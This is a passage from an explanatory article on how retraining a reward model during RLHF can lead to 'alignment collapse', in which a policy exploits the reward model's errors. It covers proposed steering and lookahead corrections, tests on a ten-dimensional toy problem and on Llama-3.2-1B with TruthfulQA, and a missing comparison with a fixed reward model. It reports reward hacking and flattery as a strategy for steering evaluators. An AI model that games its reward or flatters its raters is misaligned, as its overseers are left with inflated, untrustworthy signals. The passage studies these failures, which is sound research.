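| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, confident | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, hedged | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional wrong answer marked confident slightly lowers the reward for all confident answers at the next retraining, and these small losses add up to 1. Ordinary training leaves them out, so false confidence appears to gain 0.25 when its full effect is a loss of 0.75. With the steering term, which includes these losses, the policy would hedge its wrong answers at any audit cost above zero. But training would not favor either mark for correct answers, so the policy might never use the confident mark.

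Without the steering term, retraining can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". The policy learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, the reward model is then trained on those answers, and both move away from what people want. Retraining may correct one region of overrated answers, but by then the policy has moved to another. Similarly, in Krakauer and Johnstone's simulations, new receiver biases kept appearing after selection had removed the old ones.

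Whether a foresighted policy corrects itself depends on where the labels come from. Foresight helps in the running example because the labels are correct, so the policy can raise its later rewards only by giving the evaluator better data. A policy that looked ahead to retraining by gullible raters would have a reason to make its answers persuasive. Gauthier and colleagues describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it.

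### Collapse with correct labels

In their clearest test, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space instead of producing language. The true value of a point is 10 at a single peak and falls smoothly around it. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the exact values of points the policy has tried. Each of the 4,000 rounds consists of 15 policy steps and an update of the reward model, which receives five new points per round and keeps the latest 50.

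With ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away as it exploited errors in the reward model. It reached the peak with the steering correction. The result held across five random seeds. Mistaken raters and stale data cannot explain the drift, because the labels were exact and new ones arrived every round.

When Gauthier and colleagues widened the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared under ordinary retraining. Keeping every point ever tried also worked, even with the small network, but enlarging the memory from 1 point to 500 gave no consistent improvement. The collapse seems to require a reward model that can't represent the true values everywhere and also loses accuracy in regions the policy has left. The running example's evaluator has the second weakness when it uses only the latest data, but it can represent the true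 values perfectly, so it cycles instead of collapsing.

Developers can already use larger reward models and stored labels without any new theory, so this result could be encouraging. However, the true value in this test is a single smooth peak in ten dimensions, and nobody knows how large a reward model must be to represent what makes an answer to an open-ended question good.

The test of the correction itself is less convincing than it looks. Computing the steering term exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by

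−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score for an output, U is the output's true value and ‖∇r‖ measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. They multiply this by a chosen weight and add it to r. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. If the weight times ‖∇r‖² happened to equal 1, the corrected reward would be exactly U. The corrected policy therefore receives information about true values that the ordinary policy gets only indirectly, through the reward model, and it might do better for that reason alone.

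Another proposed version doesn't use U. It adds to an output's score a multiple of the change that the last retraining made to that score. If the score fell, the output was probably overrated and may still be, so the policy gets less reward for it. This "lookahead" correction needs only two successive versions of the reward model.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during training of the small network and found it false at all of them. The approximation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact correction at 93% of those points, which suggests that the method may work even when the assumption fails.

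### The language model test

Gauthier and colleagues then tried both corrections on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt. The developers' program picked the answer with the highest score and trained the policy to make it more likely. The program also compared that answer with a reference answer and used the result to update the reward model's final layer, while its other layers stayed fixed.

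A frozen copy of the same language model supplied the "true" preferences. It rated answers by the probability it assigned to their wording, which measures fluency more than truth. The trained policies then answered all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, picked the better of two answers, with instructions to penalize confident falsehoods.

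| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first correction has a clear advantage, but developers rarely have true preferences for every candidate answer. They could use the lookahead correction, but its advantage is small. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 52.5%. The result just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.029). That test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training. All the training runs used the same random seed, so a run with a different seed might have removed or enlarged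 the difference.

Some of the first correction's success may also come from caution. In the published sample answers, the corrected policy declined to say how much of the brain people use and whether vaccines permanently modify DNA. The policy from ordinary retraining got the first question badly wrong but answered the second correctly. A judge that punishes confident falsehoods will favor a policy that declines more often, much as the audit in the running example favors hedging. All three policies scored close to 49% on a general knowledge test, so the corrections did not make them noticeably less knowledgeable.

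### The missing comparison

All of these experiments compare ordinary retraining with corrected retraining. Gauthier and colleagues report no results for a policy trained against a fixed reward model. Their study is evidence that retraining can fail and that a correction may help, but it doesn't show that retraining is worse than keeping the reward model fixed.

We can calculate the missing comparison for the paper's simplified mathematical model. The policy again chooses a point y, and the reward model scores it as w·y, where w is a list of weights. A penalty of (b/2)‖y‖² discourages large values of y, so the policy's best choice is always y = w/b. Retraining on that one point can change the length of w but not its direction, so it can't correct weights that initially pointed slightly the wrong way.

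The reward model's weights can point in exactly the right direction and still end up too large. With small enough retraining steps, and without the slight shrinkage of weights that developers often add, the process settles where the reward model's score for the policy's output equals that output's true value. The reward model is then perfectly accurate about the only output it receives. With values from one of their simulations (a peak of 10 at a distance of 3.46, and b = 0.2), the policy settles at a distance of 4.99, where the true value is about 5.

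| Distance chosen under the original weights | True value if the weights never change | True value after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 2.00 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 3.46 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Retraining ends in the same place whatever the starting point, so it improves a poor evaluator, makes little difference to a mediocre one and makes an excellent one much worse. Whether a developer should retrain therefore depends on how good the original reward model was, which is hard to know without labels on the new policy's answers.

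For language models, the first round of the experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi comes closest to a fixed evaluator, but by the last round they had collected four times as many labels. A direct test would give every method the same total number of labels. It would train one policy against a single reward model fitted to all the labels at the start, a second against a reward model retrained over several rounds as labels are added, and a third in the same way as the second but with the lookahead correction. The test would also need several training runs per method and a measure of honesty that was not used to train any of the reward models.
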